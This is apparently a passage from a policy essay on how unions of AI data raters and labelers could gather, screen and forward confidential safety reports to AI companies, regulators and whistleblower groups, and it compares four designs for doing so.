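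The union could instead describe only what the reports have in common, for example that a guideline leads raters to approve dosages nobody has checked. The client could then suspect any rater who uses the guideline. If 200 do and five made reports, each has a one-in-40 chance of being a source. However, the client can't look up the answers and may call the complaint too vague to investigate. An independent reviewer could examine the answers and confirm the pattern without passing them to the client.

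Combining several examples from one person makes that person easier to identify. If a rater supplies two answers and the client looks for someone who handled both, the number of suspects may fall from three to one.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents with AI agents, recommends a similar tradeoff, in which reports lose some detail because they avoid narrative and use categories broad enough that each contains many reports. To protect people who report, Psst, a nonprofit that helps technology workers disclose wrongdoing, holds a first report in an encrypted "safe" until a second on the same subject arrives, then reveals both together, according to the Applied Social Media Lab's *Selfhood in the Shadows*. The lab, which helped build the safe, also worked on how someone can prove they are an insider without giving other identifying details.

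A union that always waited for a second report would hold back most of its warnings. In the table, a union with 60 members has a 29 percent chance of having at least one member among ten witnesses, but only a 4 percent chance of having at least two. A union would do better to wait by default but let a reporter who understands the risk send an urgent warning alone.

A union can also pay for lawyers. AIWI's guide for AI whistleblowers, *Get help with your legal fees*, puts the common range of legal fees in retaliation cases at $20,000 to $200,000. At $16 an hour, a rater would have to work 1,250 hours to earn the lower figure. But neither lawyers nor anonymity would protect that rater's colleagues if the client ended the whole contract, as Meta did at Sama. A union can't solve that problem without some promise from the client.

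### Sorting reports without access to the model

A union cannot inspect an unreleased model, the client's test results or other people's ratings of the same answer, so it cannot tell whether the model gives a dangerous answer half the time or once in ten thousand attempts. Its officials may also know less about medicine or software than the person reporting. A client could reasonably say that the union cannot verify anything.

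An intermediary only has to judge whether someone with access should investigate, not prove that there is a fault. NASA's analysts work from pilots' accounts without inspecting the aircraft, and a union could work from raters' accounts in the same way. It could check whether people at different vendors describe the same instruction and put the same question to the public version of a chatbot.

Even a rough check of the reports would help. If ten of 100 reports are serious, a reviewer who forwards eight of those and a fifth of the others sends the client 26 reports. Almost a third of these are serious, compared with a tenth of the original 100. The client has far less to read, but it never sees two of the serious reports. To limit that loss, the union could keep the rejected reports and reopen them when a similar one arrives.

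Outside experts could improve the check. The AI Whistleblower Initiative runs a service called Third Opinion for people who are unsure whether something they have seen is dangerous. They submit a question anonymously, without confidential details, and the initiative finds independent experts to answer it. According to *Launching Third Opinion*, the experts first commit to confidentiality. If there is time, they can also hold a Delphi round, in which experts normally see one another's answers and may revise their own. A union could use such a service to ask whether a dosage error is serious without revealing which model made it.

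The method works less well when the danger is in the confidential details. An expert can say whether a dosage is wrong in general, but may need to read the client's guideline to judge whether raters would miss the error.

### Reports as a bargaining chip

A union might delay a serious report to gain leverage in wage talks, or drop it in return for a raise. Dropping it would be worse for the public, because people outside the talks might never learn of the danger. Even an honest union would attract suspicion whenever it issued a warning just before a negotiation.

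The best way to keep a union from withholding reports or trading them for concessions is to take the decision to send them away from its negotiators. The union's rules could require staff who take no part in bargaining to send every report that passes review to the client within seven days, with a dated copy to an outside organization. The union could still use what it learned to demand longer deadlines, but the client would already have the warning.

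Such a rule would still leave a union some leverage. Pilots' unions could not trade individual reports, but they did withdraw from entire reporting programs during disputes. A union might also want to keep its ability to embarrass a client that ignores warnings. Wei and Heim found that few systems are meant both to learn from incidents and to hold companies responsible for them, because the two purposes call for different designs. Companies share more when they do not fear punishment, but the public may want companies punished for failing to act. A union would probably have to decide in advance when a report stops being confidential advice and becomes grounds for a public complaint.

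### Official recipients and their limits

The premise most likely to fail is that someone with power will accept the reports and act on them. In January 2025, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* observed that several civil society groups collected reports of AI incidents, but no mechanism committed governments or companies to respond. Some official recipients for such reports have appeared since then.

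Under SB 53, California now has a portal where members of the public, as well as developers, can report critical safety incidents in confidence, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. A rater could therefore file a report without proof of employment. But the statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, requires the form to include the reasons the event qualifies as critical. Sidhu and colleagues list the qualifying events, which include catastrophic harm and a loss of control that causes death or injury. A wrong dosage would not normally qualify here either, and New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition.

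The public may not find out what happens to these reports. They are exempt from public records requests and go to the legislature and the governor, sometimes with trade secrets removed, according to CalMatters (2025). The state will begin publishing a summary in 2027.

The European Union's AI Act offers more reporting channels. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists protected whistleblower reports and citizens' complaints to the national authorities that supervise AI products. But a complaint has to concern a breach of the act, and the act's definition of a serious incident mostly covers harm that has already occurred. A rater who spots a danger before anyone is hurt would have trouble showing that it is either a breach or a serious incident.

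Companies have internal channels too. In the Future of Life Institute's survey *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Google DeepMind and Anthropic said their policies protect contractors, as well as suppliers and vendors with access to company systems. OpenAI said its policy protects current employees and contractors. Google DeepMind said it acknowledges reports within seven days and gives an outcome within 90, but that contractors have fewer reporting channels than employees. The institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored companies on whom their policies protect, giving Anthropic and Google 10 points each, OpenAI 3, and Meta and xAI 2 each.

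### Worker representatives in incident-reporting proposals

Proposals from 2025 and 2026 for new reporting systems mostly assign the reporting to people other than unions. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose collecting reports from developers and from the businesses and people who use their systems, with reporting mandatory for severe events and voluntary for the rest. They fear that loose requirements would flood the system with poor reports. A competent union could reduce this problem by screening reports. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also focuses on developers and downstream users, although it cites NASA's confidential aviation reports as a model.

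Other proposals concern outside researchers who find flaws. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) introduces a 34-author paper that proposes a standard reporting form and legal terms that protect good-faith research. Researchers mainly need assurance that the company will not sue them or close their accounts. Data workers need that too, but they also need to keep their jobs at a vendor the company can replace.

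For the OECD's work, Perset and colleagues consulted the Trade Union Advisory Committee, which represents unions at the OECD, and their framework should let anyone report an incident. Sidhu and colleagues note that the OECD's form lists trade unions among the groups an incident may have affected. This treats unions as possible victims, which is different from asking them to collect reports or judge how the company responded.

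*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates reporting systems on matters such as official channels, legal duties, near misses and published records of what officials did. The rating's stated scope does not include worker representation, so a government could score well even if data workers had nobody to speak for them.

Wei and Heim come closest to discussing the question directly. They note that airlines run ASAPs in partnership with unions, and that unions are "virtually non-existent in the AI industry". This fairly describes most AI companies' own staff, but it overlooks the unions at vendors. Their study also leaves out whistleblowing, so it does not consider how a rater would get a report past an employer.

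The omission is understandable because few data workers have a union, and a system that relied on unions would miss most of them. But a proposal could let a union file on a worker's behalf without requiring every worker to have one. Sidhu and colleagues say there has been little work on supporting voluntary reporters, including those with limited technical knowledge. Helping such people fill in a form is ordinary work for a union.

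### Four designs

A data workers' body could run the whole reporting system. It could also take a smaller role by sharing the system with a neutral organization, referring members to specialists, or persuading the client to open a protected channel.

| Design | Who has to agree | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The union receives reports itself | Nobody outside the union | It can start at once | The client may distrust the reports or ignore them |
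| A neutral host receives them and the union sits on the review committee | The host, the union and the client | Neither side learns the reporter's name | The client can refuse to join |
| The union refers members to a whistleblower group | The whistleblower group | Free and confidential legal advice | The groups are small and cannot compel an answer |
| The client signs a binding agreement covering its vendors' workers | The client and the union | It could protect the vendor's contract | The client has little reason to sign |

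**The union receives the reports.** The Data Labelers Association or the Alphabet Workers Union could do this with a secure form, a few trained reviewers and a rule for forwarding reports. This design is the easiest to test because nobody else has to consent, but the objections about expertise and leverage are also strongest here. A stolen or carelessly shared file could expose every reporter, so the union should keep names only as long as it needs them, as NASA does. Workers would also need legal advice before sending text that an NDA might cover.

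Suppose a rater reports to a neutral host that a guideline encourages people to approve unchecked medical answers. The host calls her, removes her name and finds two similar reports from another vendor. It sends a combined account to a committee with a safety engineer from the client, a union representative and an independent expert. The committee recommends a longer deadline, and the client must give a written reason if it refuses. The union representative helps judge the case but never learns who reported it, and so cannot leak or trade the name.

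This design addresses more of the objections than any other. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues from aviation that operators, regulators and investigators should be separate, because otherwise companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicize them. In the United States, the host could be the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards but does not regulate AI companies. Wei and Heim mention bills in Congress to create or study voluntary reporting there. But Gailmard and colleagues describe the government's AI testing center as short of money and staff, with a budget of $10 million in fiscal year 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute.

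The larger difficulty is getting clients to take part. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 American railroads had joined NASA's confidential reporting system for the industry by 2022. AI companies compete more fiercely than railroads and are reluctant to share information about their models, so a data workers' body running a voluntary system might attract even fewer.

**Referring cases to a whistleblower group** requires the least expertise from the union, and groups already exist that might take them. AIWI's *Psst*, a profile of the nonprofit, says that insiders can either talk to one of its lawyers for free or deposit information in its safe and wait for a match. They can remain anonymous throughout. Psst accepts concerns about conduct that is harmful but legal, and people may come forward with only part of the story, so a rater could report a strange instruction without knowing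 what happened to the answers. According to AIWI's *Psst.org*, which does not explicitly exclude contractors, Psst accepts current and former technology insiders anywhere in the world.

Psst's focus may still cause trouble for data workers, because it does not concentrate on individual labor issues, though it will refer people to other lawyers. A rater with an impossible deadline would therefore do best to stress the danger to the public when approaching Psst, but American labor law gives the same rater a reason to stress the working condition. A union that referred workers to Psst would need to record both the danger and the working condition, so that seeking Psst's help did not weaken a worker's later claim before the labor board.

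The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) describes its mission as supporting "frontier AI employees". A GlobalLogic rater works on a frontier model but is not an employee of the company that makes it. AIWI might well help the rater, and its services do not obviously depend on a job title, but vendors' workers are not its main audience. AIWI can also bring technical experts to other whistleblower groups, most of which have none of their own, according to its *Contact Hub*.

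Two more groups offer free legal help and grants. LASST funds legal costs in AI safety cases but handles only American legal issues, so a labeler in Nairobi with a claim under Kenyan law would need help from another group. The Signals Network works globally and can also pay for living expenses, security and mental health care during a case. AIWI lists Daniel Motaung among the people these organizations have supported, so at least one moderator at a vendor has received this kind of help.

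These efforts are small. Psst received roughly 100 requests for support in its first year, 55 of them through a test version of the safe, according to GIJN. Semafor's *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* reported that it had five employees. A union could make these groups' work easier by collecting similar reports and sending them together. But the groups have no power over a client and can come under pressure themselves. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one company apparently threatened to retaliate against the AI Whistleblower Initiative after it made contact.

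Congress could make referral safer by protecting AI whistleblowers. In June 2026, Senators Grassley and Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defense bill with protections nearly identical to those in Grassley's AI whistleblower bill. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says the amendment gives these protections their best chance of reaching a vote. Even if they became law, a client could still stop buying work from a whistleblower's vendor.

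A binding agreement with the client would have to include a promise to keep a vendor's contract after a warning, which only the client can make, and an outside check on that promise. It would also have to let vendors' workers report directly to the client, forbid both the client and the vendor to punish them, and set a deadline for a reply.

The policies at Google DeepMind and Anthropic already contain some of this, but a company can rewrite its own policy, and a union has no obvious way to enforce it. It is also unclear whether a phrase such as "suppliers and vendors" covers each rater or only the firm that employs them. A signed agreement could specify who is covered and send disputes to an arbitrator.

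A client's lawyers might object that promises about how a vendor disciplines its workers would help prove that the client is a joint employer. Lawmakers could remove this obstacle by specifying that a promise to protect safety reports does not count as evidence of control over the vendor's workers. Unions might dislike the exception, since they want clients to be joint employers, but they would lose little if it covered only these promises.

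A reason for the client to sign is harder to find. The best one may be that the client would rather learn about a fault from a worker than from a newspaper. If Meta's labelers had been able to report to it directly, Meta could have removed the intimate clips and warned its customers before the story appeared. But their reports could also have left a written record that Meta knew about the problem.
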